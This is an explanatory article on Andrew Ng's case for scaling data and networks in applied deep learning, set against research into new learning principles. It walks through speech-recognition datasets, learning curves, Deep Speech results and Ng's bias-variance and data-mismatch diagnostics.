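# Andrew Ng's strategy of scaling data for applied deep learning, compared with research into new learning principles

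## What deep learning is, and who Andrew Ng is

Deep learning is the practice of training neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic units, to turn inputs into outputs. A network might name the object in a photograph, transcribe a sound recording or predict the next word of a sentence. Engineers collect examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the ones they want. Speech recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots work this way.

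Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and later led AI research at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Since about 2008 he has argued that deep learning advances mainly through scale, meaning larger networks trained on more data with more computing power. He also thinks the most useful work is in applying deep learning. Other researchers object that people learn far more than neural networks do from far fewer examples, and that machines therefore need new ways of learning. Recognising a single spoken word is a simple task that shows roughly how a network learns, which is the background needed to follow this debate.

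### Teaching a network to recognise a word

Phones detect phrases such as "Hey Siri" with a small program that runs on the phone itself, since streaming all audio to a server would cost a lot and intrude on people's privacy. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a public collection of recordings that Warden put together at Google Brain for building such programs. Volunteers read out words shown on a web page, and a full session took about six minutes and produced 135 clips. The collection holds 105,829 clips of 35 words, including "yes", "stop" and "seven", from 2,618 speakers, and no clip is longer than a second.

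Each clip is a training example, and its label is the word the speaker meant to say. People mumble and misread, so the labels need checking. Warden had a crowd worker listen to each clip and type the word they heard, and he discarded any clip where that word differed from the label.

To a computer, a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers, one for each reading from the microphone. A neural network passes these numbers through its layers, often after they are converted into a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. Every unit in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight on that connection, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. In a review article for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the field's pioneers, compared the weights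 to knobs and wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them. The last layer of a network for Warden's standard task gives twelve scores: one for each of ten command words, one for "unknown word" and one for silence.

Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the scores. Suppose a volunteer says "no" and the network gives its highest score to "go". The training procedure computes an error, a single number that grows with the gap between the scores the network gave and the scores it should have given. It then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, working backward from the output one layer at a time, a method called backpropagation. The procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In practice, it averages over a small batch of clips before each step and repeats with new batches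 until the average error stops falling.

The network has to learn from data that "no" and "go" differ in their opening consonant. In older systems, an engineer, often with years of expertise in sound, would have designed a detector for such features by hand. LeCun and colleagues consider the key aspect of deep learning to be that a general-purpose procedure learns these features from data.

A low error on the training clips is weak evidence that the network can recognise words, because with enough weights it could fit the recordings themselves, including the hum of one volunteer's laptop, and then fail on a new speaker. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training, as a test set, and measure the error on those. Warden's download comes with two lists of clips to hold back. The validation list is for repeated checks while developers adjust their settings, and the testing list is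 only for measuring a trained model. The second list is needed because developers who keep checking the same held-out clips, and keep whichever settings do best on them, end up fitting the system to those clips too. Ng makes a similar complaint about the public benchmarks for today's models in his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He thinks teams tune towards those benchmarks at least indirectly.

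Warden's best baseline model got 88.2% of the test clips right, but these were isolated words centred in one-second recordings. When he played the baseline model a continuous ten-minute stream of audio, with nothing marking where words started or ended, it caught only 49% of the words and named 46% correctly. It raised no false alarms, which is important for a product that listens all day. So examples not seen in training can still be much easier than the conditions in which a product is used, and a fair amount of applied machine learning goes into closing that gap.

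### Labels, hidden pieces and rewards

The word recogniser uses supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Somebody has to supply those answers, and for many tasks this is the expensive part.

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels by hiding part of the data and having the network predict it from the rest. Language models learn this way by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

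Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. A program might play a game many thousands of times, with a win as the reward, and gradually come to favour the moves that led to wins.

Ng has also worked on learning from unlabelled data, so the debate isn't simply between labelled data and everything else. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, complained that an ordinary system for telling cars from motorcycles needs tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Their team at Google trained a network with more than a billion connections on unlabelled stills from YouTube, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats without being given any pictures labelled "cat". In MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), a profile of Ng at Baidu, the reporter remarked that no child needs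 50,000 labelled images to recognise a kitten. Adam Coates, Ng's long-standing collaborator and head of Baidu's Silicon Valley lab, hoped to find algorithms that learn as people do, by wandering around and seeing how things work, which is very close to what Ng's critics want.

Still, learning from labelled data was more successful in the short run. LeCun and colleagues reported that training a network first on unlabelled data, a technique that had helped revive the field around 2006, was necessary only when the set of labelled examples was small.

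### The learning curve

Much of the evidence in this debate consists of learning curves, which plot a model's error on held-out examples against the amount of training data. The error starts high, drops steeply, and then falls more slowly as the amount of data grows.

Baidu's researchers published a good example in *Deep Speech 2* (2015), on a system that transcribes whole sentences. They trained the same network, with 68 million weights, on larger and larger portions of their English recordings and measured its word error rate on speech it had not trained on. Word error rate is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words for every hundred spoken.

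| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Increasing the training data from 120 hours of speech to 1,200 removed about 15 errors per hundred words on ordinary recordings. The next tenfold increase, to 12,000 hours, removed about 5. Errors were still falling at that size, the largest tested, and they were falling faster for noisy recordings than for ordinary ones.

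Warden's collection gives two points on a similar curve. He trained the same model on the first version, which had 64,727 clips, and on the larger second version. On the same test clips, its accuracy rose from 82.7% to 88.2%, which removed about a third of the mistakes. The comparison isn't perfectly clean because the second version also added new speakers and words, but accuracy rose with more data, as it usually does.

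People on both sides accept curves like these but disagree about how to interpret them. Someone with a product to improve sees that more recordings will probably help and can estimate by how much, while someone interested in how learning works may be struck that each further gain takes several times as much data as the one before. Researchers call the improvement per example or hour of practice sample efficiency, and it looks poor at the right-hand end of the curve.

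### Ng's career

Ng joined Stanford's faculty in 2002, and in 2008 his group presented work on training neural networks with graphics chips, which do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. In 2010, according to a 2023 profile in TIME, he sent Google's leadership a proposal to train neural networks on vast amounts of data with large amounts of computing power. Google accepted, and Google Brain started in 2011. That year he also taught an online machine learning course to more than 100,000 people, which led him and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller to found the online course company Coursera in 2012. Baidu hired him as chief scientist in May 2014. His AI group there grew to about 1,300 people, and he announced his resignation in March 2017, according to Reuters' *Baidu Chief Scientist Andrew Ng Resigns from China Search Giant* (2017). Since then he has mostly taught AI and applied it.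 In 2017 he started DeepLearning.AI, which offers online courses, and that December Quartz covered the launch of Landing AI, which builds AI for manufacturers and had the electronics maker Foxconn as its first partner. The AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups, followed in January 2018 with $175 million, according to the Associated Press' *AI researcher Ng launches $175 million investment fund* (2018). His newest company is LearnVector, an AI tutoring venture. Dina's *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m* (2026) reported that Coursera bought a third of it.

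### What the disagreement is about

Around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, who later co-wrote the *Nature* review, advised Ng to concentrate on inventing algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Ng recalls this in a 2024 letter to his readers, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, and adds that small experiments at Stanford had already convinced him otherwise.

Researchers disagree about whether progress is held back mainly by data and how people use it, or by the lack of better ways to learn. On the first view, the existing learning principles, general rules such as next-word prediction or learning from reward, are good enough for a great deal of work, and gains will come from training on more or cleaner examples and finding problems worth solving. On the second view, each improvement takes more data than the last, and adding data will never produce a machine that learns the way a person does. Some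 researchers who hold the second view want to build in more knowledge from the start, while others want systems that learn by predicting the world or acting in it.

The answer depends on whether one is trying to build useful products now or AI with human-like general ability, and the debate often mixes these two goals. The second is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

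The second version of Warden's speech dataset added four command words, "backward", "forward", "follow" and "learn", each of which needed around 1,600 recordings. A company that wants a voice-controlled appliance can manage this by finding volunteers and paying for some checking. But a person who hears an unfamiliar name two or three times can usually recognise it in another voice, so for anyone who wants machines to match people in general, needing 1,600 recordings is the problem to solve.

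Ng once linked the two goals himself, suggesting in a 2010 proposal that training on enough data with enough computing power could lead to AGI. In 2023 he told TIME that AGI felt "quite far" off, and that he was very confident that scaling up existing transformers, the type of network behind current language models, would not be enough without further technical breakthroughs. In his 2026 letter he defends building valuable applications, "even ones that fall well short of AGI". So he can consistently hold that data and its use are what limit most products, and agree with his critics that something is missing for AGI.

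In the same letter, he proposes a test for AGI that is closer still to their view. A judge would design several days of work for the machine to do on an ordinary computer, without revealing it in advance. For example, the machine might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. It would pass if it did the job as well as a skilled human. Because the machine would have to learn an unfamiliar job from a few days of instruction, the test partly measures sample efficiency.

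The two goals are distinct, but progress toward one can affect the other. A method that learned a new word from five clips would be very useful to the maker of that voice-controlled appliance. And a system trained at great scale on ordinary text might turn out to learn quickly from a handful of examples, which would make the case for new principles much weaker.

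## Ng's case for scale, from Stanford to today

### One learning algorithm

Ng's case for scale began with an idea about how the brain learns. According to a 2013 profile in Wired, he dreamed as a boy of building thinking machines, gave up the idea at university, and as a professor discouraged his students from pursuing it. Many researchers at the time thought that intelligence came from thousands of specialised parts, so engineers would need separate programs for vision, speech and so on, which looked like more work than anyone could finish. Around 2006 he came across the "one algorithm" hypothesis, which the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins had popularised. According to this hypothesis, the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses much the same learning procedure for sight, hearing and touch, and each region's job depends mainly on which signals reach it.

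The best-known evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT, which rerouted nerve fibres in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. As the ferrets grew, cells in that region came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use the region to see. Their sight through it was less sharp than normal, and the cells formed a less orderly map. The experiments are therefore good evidence that young cortex is flexible, but weaker evidence that all of it learns by a single procedure.

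The idea encouraged Ng because it made the problem smaller. If one general procedure underlies all the senses, engineers need to find something close to it, then supply enough simulated neurons and experience. Scale matters in this argument because a good procedure might look useless in a small network with little data. But the argument also depends on the procedure being roughly right, which is a claim about a learning principle.

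### Two experiments at Stanford

Ng's group at first worked mainly on methods that learn from unlabelled data, including sparse coding and deep belief networks. Sparse coding takes thousands of small patches from photographs and looks for a set of building blocks that can rebuild any patch by adding together just a few of them. For natural images, the building blocks are mostly short edges at different angles, much like the patterns that some cells in the visual cortex respond to. A deep belief network learns features one layer at a time, with each layer modelling the output of the layer below.

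Both methods were very slow to train. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, estimated that the deep belief networks in several recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and they wanted to train one with 100 million. They pointed to language research, where simple, old models for tasks like spelling correction had beaten newer, more complex ones just because researchers could train them on far more text. They suspected the same might be true of their own methods.

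Their solution was a graphics card of the kind sold for video games, with 240 small processors that work in parallel. Moving data on and off the card took much longer than the arithmetic. When they multiplied two large grids of numbers, for example, the calculation took only 0.5% of the time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent over training examples in large, infrequent batches. For a network with 45 million weights, the card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while an ordinary two-core processor needed more than a day. The speed-up grew with the size of the network, from about 13-fold for the smallest they tried to more than 70-fold for the largest. A network of about 100 million weights would take around a day instead of several weeks.

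The paper reported only running times, so it did not show whether bigger networks would perform better. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) tested this in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They compared four ways of learning features from unlabelled patches of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600. Every method generally improved with more features.

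K-means did best. This decades-old method sorts patches into groups of similar ones and keeps the average patch of each group. The system then described each new patch by how close it was to each average, with a zero for any average that was further away than usual. A simple classifier learned from labelled photographs which descriptions went with which category. The system got 77.9% of test photographs right with 1,600 features and 79.6% with 4,000. The best earlier result was 78.9%, from a network with two layers, and two earlier networks with three layers had scored 65.3% and 71.0%.

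The margin over that best earlier result is under a point, so the experiment is better evidence that a crude method with many features can match an elaborate one than that it will beat it. Design still mattered a good deal, because K-means with the same 1,600 features fell to 68.6% when the team described each patch only by its single nearest average. They also tried the system on a new dataset, STL-10, which has plenty of unlabelled photographs but only 100 labelled ones per category, and it got just 51.5% right. They concluded that their method was strongest with large labelled training sets. This is a first sign of a recurring pattern in Ng's work, in which methods that he hoped would reduce the need for labels did best where labels were plentiful.

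### The cat network and its cheap rebuild

After Google accepted Ng's proposal, he could test the same idea with far more computing power. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) describe the experiment behind the famous cat in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network with a billion weights for three days on 10 million stills, each from a different YouTube video, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in all. The largest comparable networks they knew of had about 10 million weights. They estimated that the human visual cortex was still a million times larger than their network.

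The network was an autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its own input. Training reduced the difference between each image and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grew with the activity of the units. The penalty pushed the network to encode each image with a few strongly active units, and the researchers hoped that some of these would come to represent whole objects.

The team then searched the trained network for a unit that could tell faces from other things. About a third of the 37,000 test images were faces, so answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The best unit scored 81.7%, and it still responded when they moved a face, resized it or turned it to one side. The best units for cats and human bodies scored about 75% and 77%. The researchers chose each unit and its cut-off point using the same images they scored it on, which inflates these scores a little, but the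 same search in an untrained copy of the network found nothing better than 67.0% for faces. When they removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face, the best score dropped to 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them. Le and colleagues took this to suggest that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces together without guidance because it has seen many of them, which is quite close to the idea that had drawn Ng back to AI.

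The evidence that this kind of learning was useful came from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues trained the network further on the labels, and it put 15.8% of photographs in the right one of about 22,000 categories, compared with the previous best of 9.3%. The same network trained on the labels alone, from random starting weights, reached 13.6%. So about two-thirds of the gain came from training a very large network on labelled data, and a third came from the unlabelled images. The unlabelled images made more of a difference on a smaller version with 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1% without them, slightly below the earlier record of 16.7%, and 19.2% with them.

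Few laboratories could borrow 1,000 machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, rebuilt the experiment at Stanford on three machines, each with four graphics chips. The obstacle this time was communication between the machines. A chip could compute its changes to the weights in milliseconds per image, but copying those changes over ordinary network cable would take at least eight seconds. The team bought much faster connections and had each chip process its own region of the image. Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best unit for detecting faces scored 88.2% on a test similar to Google's. MIT Technology Review put the system's cost at $20,000, a fiftieth of what Google's cost.

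Coates and colleagues then used 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights on the same 10 million images, and the results got worse. The best face unit scored 86.5%, and the scores for bodies and cats fell from 80.2% to 74.5% and from 73.0% to 69.4%. Some adjustment improved the scores slightly. They wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. This result, published by Ng's own group, is awkward for any simple version of the case for scale.

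### Deep Speech

At Baidu, Ng and Coates hoped to build software that learns without labels, but their lab's best-known work used thousands of hours of labelled speech. Most speech recognisers at the time processed recordings in stages. Engineers designed features of the sound by hand, one stage matched those features to phonemes (the basic units of sound, such as the "k" in "cat"), and others turned phonemes into words. Specialists tuned each stage separately. In *Deep Speech*, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) replaced most of this with a single network that takes in a chart of the sound and outputs a probability for each letter of the alphabet at each moment. A separate model of English, built from written text, then helps to choose the most likely sentence, for example by changing "bostin" to "boston".

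The network needed far more transcribed speech than most public collections offered. The team recorded 5,000 hours of speech from 9,600 people reading aloud, and public datasets brought the total to more than 7,000 hours. They also wanted the system to work in noisy places, where gathering labelled recordings is impractical, so they added sounds from online videos to clean recordings. If they had reused the same ten hours of noise repeatedly, the network could have memorised it and learned to subtract it, so they mixed together many short clips. They discarded any clip whose balance of high and low sounds differed too much from that of real noisy recordings. Because people change their voices to be heard over noise, the team also played loud noise through some readers' headphones while recording them. With fresh noise on each of 15 to 20 passes through the data, the network trained on more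 than 100,000 hours of different audio.

On a test of noisy recordings from places such as a cafeteria and a car in the rain, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's system, the best of four commercial ones. On clean recordings both had error rates of about 6.6%. The noisy test was small, with 82 scored recordings, and Hannun and colleagues had made it themselves. They left out recordings for which any system returned nothing, which if anything helped the systems that had failed. A separate experiment is better evidence of the value of data. They trained one network on 5,000 hours of plain recordings and another on the same recordings with noise added. The added noise made almost no difference on clean speech, but it reduced the error rate on noisy speech from 28.7% to 22.6%, or by about a fifth, without requiring recordings of new speakers.

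The next version, *Deep Speech 2*, used 11,940 hours of English, and the table in the previous section shows its learning curve. The researchers reported that errors fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. The drop was 39% between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, although the first tenfold increase had removed more than half of the errors. If the 40% rate held, errors would fall from 8.5 per hundred words at 12,000 hours to about 5 at 120,000 hours and 3 at 1.2 million hours, which is roughly 137 years of continuous speech.

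Larger networks helped too. When the team increased one type of network from 18 million to 100 million weights, errors on ordinary recordings fell from 10.6% to 7.8%. Improvements in design gave gains of a similar size. With the number of weights fixed at 38 million, going from one recurrent layer (a layer that carries information forward and backward through the recording) to seven, and adding a technique that steadies training, cut errors from 13.6% to 9.5%. The researchers also suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as the number of hours of recordings, an idea Ng later built on.

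The Mandarin system is the most interesting part for the one-algorithm hypothesis. The team trained nearly the same design on 9,400 hours of Mandarin speech. The main changes were to let it choose among about 6,000 characters and to adapt the accompanying language model to characters. They did not build in a pronunciation dictionary or any information about tones, which distinguish words in Mandarin. On 100 short utterances like those used in voice search, the system had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 4.0% for five people working together. On a different set, its error rate was 5.7%, compared with 9.7% for one person working alone.

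In English, the system beat paid transcribers on three of four tests of people reading aloud. In real background noise, however, its error rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.8% for the transcribers, who were also better on most accents. By then, Google's products had gained from the same approach. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (New York Times, 2016) reported that Google Brain had made speech recognition on Android phones almost as good as human transcription.

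### The rocket and the learning curve

In talks and interviews around 2015, Ng compared building AI to building a rocket, with the neural network as the engine and data as the fuel. A rocket with a huge engine and little fuel won't reach orbit, and one with a tiny engine and a lot of fuel won't get off the ground. Too little data might explain the disappointing results of the network with 11.2 billion weights, since Coates and colleagues made the network six times larger without adding data. But they suspected that it needed better algorithms, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

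Ng made the point more carefully in *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*, a 2016 talk to people who build such systems. To explain why neural networks had suddenly started to work when the basic ideas were decades old, he drew a graph of performance against the amount of data. Older learning methods improve at first and then level off. A small neural network does slightly better, a medium one better again, and a large one keeps improving for longest. The internet and mobile phones had meanwhile increased the data available for many problems, though not all. He thought this was the main reason for the success of deep learning, and that the best performance needed both a large network and a lot of data.

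Ng cautioned that the ranking of the methods isn't fixed on the left side of the graph, where data is scarce. Systems there rely heavily on features that people design by hand, so someone using an older method may well beat someone using a neural network by working harder on those features.

The results in the first Deep Speech paper provide a rough test of this sketch, including the caveat. Hannun and colleagues reported error rates on a standard benchmark of telephone conversations for their own network and for a hybrid system, which uses a neural network for just one stage of the traditional chain.

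| System | Trained on 300 hours | Trained on 2,000 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Deep Speech | 25.9% | 16.0% |

With 300 hours of training speech, the single network was clearly worse than both the hybrid and the best published system, which had an error rate of 18.4%. With 2,300 hours it beat them both, while the hybrid barely improved when trained on 2,000 hours. The lines cross as they do in Ng's sketch, though the comparison exaggerates the effect of data a little because the better Deep Speech result averages the outputs of four networks.

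In the same talk Ng applied this reasoning to end-to-end deep learning, which means training one network to go straight from the raw input to the final answer, as Deep Speech nearly did. He was proud of having been right about speech. He used to say that phonemes were "a fantasy of linguists", and a linguist once yelled at him for it at a meeting at Stanford. But he warned against training end to end everywhere. Doctors sometimes estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. In principle one network could learn to do this directly, but too few X-rays are labelled with ages. He thought it better to train a network to find the bones, measure them, and look up the age in existing tables. He also thought that a network could learn to steer a car directly from camera images with enough data, but that nobody yet had enough.

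Ng's strategy has always included built-in knowledge. He thinks engineers should use it as a substitute for data when data is scarce, and expects it to lose value as data accumulates. Many of his critics think some built-in knowledge will always be necessary.

### Three groups and "other"

Ng also sorted the field into four groups in the talk. The first was general-purpose networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The second was models for sequences such as speech and text, and the third was models for images. He thought these three groups were producing almost all the value companies were getting from AI. The fourth, which he called "other", held everything else, including reinforcement learning, sparse coding and unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data.

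This grouping put much of his own earlier research in the "other" group, which earned almost nothing. He said that he found unsupervised learning especially exciting, that the "other" group "might be the future of AI", and that he encouraged people to research it. But he also told the audience that if they had to build a product on Monday, they would most likely use something from the three established groups.

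The two remarks are compatible because one is about what to build now and the other is about where new abilities will come from. Both have held up fairly well. Supervised learning remained very useful in products. Today's language models combine one of the established groups, sequence models, with two methods from "other". They first learn from unlabelled text by predicting the next word, and then often improve through reinforcement learning. They are also enormous, so people who credit scale and people who credit learning principles can both cite them as evidence.

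### How far Ng expects scale to go

Ng told TIME in 2023 that he had been "quite bullish" about AGI when he wrote to Google in 2010, and that he still saw no reason why people wouldn't build it someday. He still sees scale as a way to make systems better, but he rejects the idea that making one existing type of network larger and larger will be enough to reach AGI.

In 2026 Ng still estimated that AGI was decades away. By late that year, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

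Ng is cautious partly because of how companies define AGI. In his New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he complained that they promise it within a few quarters by quietly choosing an easier definition. He thought this misleads students, some of whom avoid subjects they expect AI to make pointless, and chief executives, some of whom plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two. He also feared that inflated expectations could create an investment bubble whose collapse would cut off money for useful work, as had happened to AI in earlier decades.

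His remedy is the test described in the previous section. He calls it the Turing-AGI Test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in a text conversation. Ng thinks fooling people is the wrong skill to measure. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, programs did well by imitating human typing mistakes. Either a machine or a skilled professional can take Ng's test, using a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. He wants the judge to be free to invent any job because a fixed set of questions covers only a narrow part of intelligence.

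Ng wrote that it would be good if every system failed the test, because that would lower expectations and make continued investment more secure. The test is demanding, but Ng doesn't specify in the letter how many jobs or judges a system would have to face. A machine could match a skilled person in one call centre and still be far from doing every intellectual task that a human can, so a convincing pass would have to cover many different jobs.

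## How Ng's teams decide between more data and better data

Larger networks and more data both cost money, and often only one of them will help a given system. In his 2016 talk, Ng said that much of an engineer's skill lies in choosing what to do when a trained system isn't good enough. The team could collect more examples, train for longer, build a bigger network or try a different design, and a poor choice can waste months. He taught a way to choose using only a few error rates.

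### Measuring the gaps

The team measures how often people get the task wrong, how often the network gets its training examples wrong, and how often it gets the development set wrong. "Development set" is Ng's name for the held-out examples that engineers check repeatedly while they adjust a system, which Warden called the validation list. Ng calls the gap between human error and training error the bias, and the gap between training error and error on new examples of the same kind the variance. The team then works on the larger gap. Ng warned the statisticians in his audience that he uses "bias" and "variance" more loosely than they do.

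Suppose people mishear 1% of clips, and the network gets 5% of the training clips and 6% of the development clips wrong. The bias is four points and the variance one, so the main problem is that the network fits its training clips poorly. Ng would train a bigger network, or train the same one for longer. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a draft book that expands on the talk, explains why more data would hardly help. A network usually does worse on new examples than on ones it has trained on, so its development error is unlikely to fall much below 5%, and extra training examples only make the training set harder to fit.

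Now suppose people again mishear 1%, but the network gets 2% of the training clips and 6% of the development clips wrong. It has learned its training clips well but does poorly on new ones, so Ng would get more data. A team that can't do so might stop training early or use regularisation, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training clips, for example by penalising large weights. Both usually raise the bias a little.

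With older learning methods, most ways of reducing bias increased variance, and vice versa. Ng thought this was less of a problem in deep learning, because a bigger network mainly reduces bias and more data mainly reduces variance, so a team nearly always has something to try next. He called this a "dumb formula" that was enough to do very well on a lot of problems. His flow chart also includes trying a new network design to reduce either one, but he described that as hard, and in the book he calls its results less predictable. Researchers looking for new ways of learning are working on something close to this option. Ng encouraged engineers to learn about new designs, but he didn't want a project to depend on finding one.

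The human error rate can change the diagnosis. If a network has 8% error in training and 10% in development, variance is the bigger problem when people have 7.5% error, but bias is the bigger problem when they have 1%. Ng gave his audience the example of a medical image that an untrained person misreads 3% of the time, a typical doctor 1%, an expert 0.7%, and a team of experts 0.5%. He would use 0.5% as the human error rate, because that rate stands in for the lowest possible error, which the team has shown is 0.5% or less.

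Progress often slows once a system passes human level, partly because people can no longer supply better labels than the system's own answers or explain its mistakes, and engineers can no longer use human performance to estimate how much the system can still improve. Ng advised looking for a subset of the data where people still do better. For example, Baidu's speech system had passed people on short clips heard out of context, but it might still be far worse than people on one accent.

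The procedure identifies the problem but doesn't estimate how much it would cost to fix. Baidu reported that Deep Speech 2's errors fell by 40% for every tenfold increase in data. At that rate, halving the errors takes about 23 times as much speech data, so a team with high variance may know that it needs more data but be unable to afford enough.

### When the training data is of the wrong kind

The two gaps are enough to guide this decision when the training examples resemble what the product will encounter in use. Ng described a Baidu product for which most of the available speech was different, a rear-view mirror that takes spoken requests for directions. In his simplified figures, the company had 50,000 hours of speech from many sources, but its product managers collected only 10 hours from drivers talking to the mirror.

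In the past, engineers would have built a separate model for the mirror. Ng recommended training one large network on all the general speech and using the 10 hours of mirror recordings to define the goal, with five hours for the development set and five for the final test. He thought it a serious mistake to take the development set from the general speech and test only on the mirror, because the team could spend months improving the wrong thing. He compared it to telling people to go north and then, when they reach Oakland, asking why they aren't in San Francisco.

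If the network does well on the general speech it was trained on and badly on speech recorded in cars, the cause might be variance, or it might be the difference between the two kinds of speech. To find out, Ng holds back a little of the general speech, say 20 hours, as a training-development set that the network doesn't train on. If the network does well on those 20 hours and badly on the car speech, the cause is what Ng calls data mismatch.

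| | High bias | High variance | Data mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Training error | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Training-development error | not needed | not needed | 2.1% |
| Development error | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Largest gap | 4 points | 4 points | 7.9 points |
| Ng's first remedy | bigger network, longer training | more data | data closer to real use |

In the mismatch case, another 50,000 hours of general speech would be nearly useless, because the variance is only 0.1 points. The team needs speech that sounds as if it were recorded in a car, and Ng admits that there may be no clear way forward if the team can't get any.

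Ng also explains when adding data from a different source does harm. Pictures of cats from the internet can help an app that receives blurry phone pictures, because a cat gets the same label in both and a large enough network can learn from both. But if a team wants to predict New York house prices from size, adding sales from Detroit will hurt, because houses of the same size sell for very different prices in the two cities. To use both sets of sales, the team must also give the network the city.

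*Machine Learning Yearning* describes learning from one kind of data and generalising to another as an important research problem. People often do this without trying, as when someone who learned a language in classrooms follows it in a noisy street. Ng's critics consider this ability one of the main things machines lack.

### Making data, and where it goes wrong

A team that can't record enough speech in cars can sometimes make it by adding road noise to clean recordings, much as the Deep Speech team did. Ng gave another example, from software that reads text in photographs. A program chooses a word and a font at random and pastes the word over a random picture, and the word serves as the label. The pasted text has to match real photographs in blur and contrast. Ng recalled that Tao Wang, a Stanford student, worked on this for months with very little progress, then found the right settings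 and had enough data to build one of the best such systems of its time.

Pictures from a game such as Grand Theft Auto can be poor training data for a system that recognises cars, even though they look realistic and can show each car from any angle. The game might have only about 20 designs of car, and players don't notice the repeats. A network trained on 100,000 such pictures could learn those 20 designs and fail on the cars in an ordinary street. The Deep Speech team mixed many short clips of noise to avoid the same problem with sound.

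Ng's error rates would reveal this problem if the development set contains photographs of real cars. The network would do well on new pictures from the game and badly on the photographs, which is a mismatch. Identifying exactly what is unrealistic about the game's pictures is much harder, and Ng says his teams have sometimes needed weeks to get synthetic data close enough to help.

### Splitting the task when labels are scarce

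For some tasks a team can neither collect nor create enough labelled examples. Ng's plan for estimating a child's age from a hand X-ray works around this by finding and measuring the bones first. A single network trained on the few X-rays labelled with ages would have high variance, with no more data to reduce it. But people can mark the bones on X-rays that have no recorded age, so labels are easier to get for the part of the task that the network has to learn.

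Most teams building self-driving cars in 2016 also split their task into parts. One part of the system detected other cars and pedestrians, a second planned a path around them, and a third worked out how to steer. Ng thought that a single network doing all of this would need an immense amount of data, whereas engineers could write a sophisticated planner by hand, so the system did not have to learn planning from examples. He also complained that researchers can nearly always train a network on a fashionable pairing of input and output and publish a paper about it, whether or not it is a good idea.

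### Looking at the mistakes

Ng recommends error analysis for deciding which examples to collect, because an overall error rate can't show this. The team looks through about 100 development examples that the system got wrong and counts the causes.

In Ng's example, an app that finds pictures of cats has a 10% error rate and sometimes mistakes dogs for cats. An engineer wants to spend a month adding software that handles dogs better. If dogs account for 5 of 100 misclassified pictures, a perfect fix would only reduce the error rate from 10% to 9.5%. If they account for 50, it could halve the error rate. Checking the 100 pictures at a minute each takes less than two hours. Ng says many engineers are reluctant to check because starting on a new idea feels more exciting.

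Ng keeps a spreadsheet of the system's mistakes with a column for each cause, such as "dog", "lion or panther" and "blurry", and adds columns as he notices new patterns. One of them may be "mislabelled", for pictures that the system classified correctly but a person had labelled wrongly. Correcting these labels matters more as the system improves. If the error rate is 10% and bad labels account for 0.6 points of it, Ng wouldn't hurry to correct them. Once the team has reduced the error rate to 2%, the same 0.6 points are 30% of the remaining mistakes, and they make it harder to tell which of two versions of the system is better.

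### Holding the code fixed

In March 2021, Ng began a public campaign for what he calls data-centric AI with a letter to his readers, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2* (2021). In it, he describes an AI system as code plus data. Researchers usually keep a standard dataset fixed and improve the code. Ng urged teams to keep the code fixed and improve the data for many practical applications, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples. He also objected to the common joke that 80% of machine learning is cleaning data, arguing that if this is most of the work, doing it well is the team's main job.

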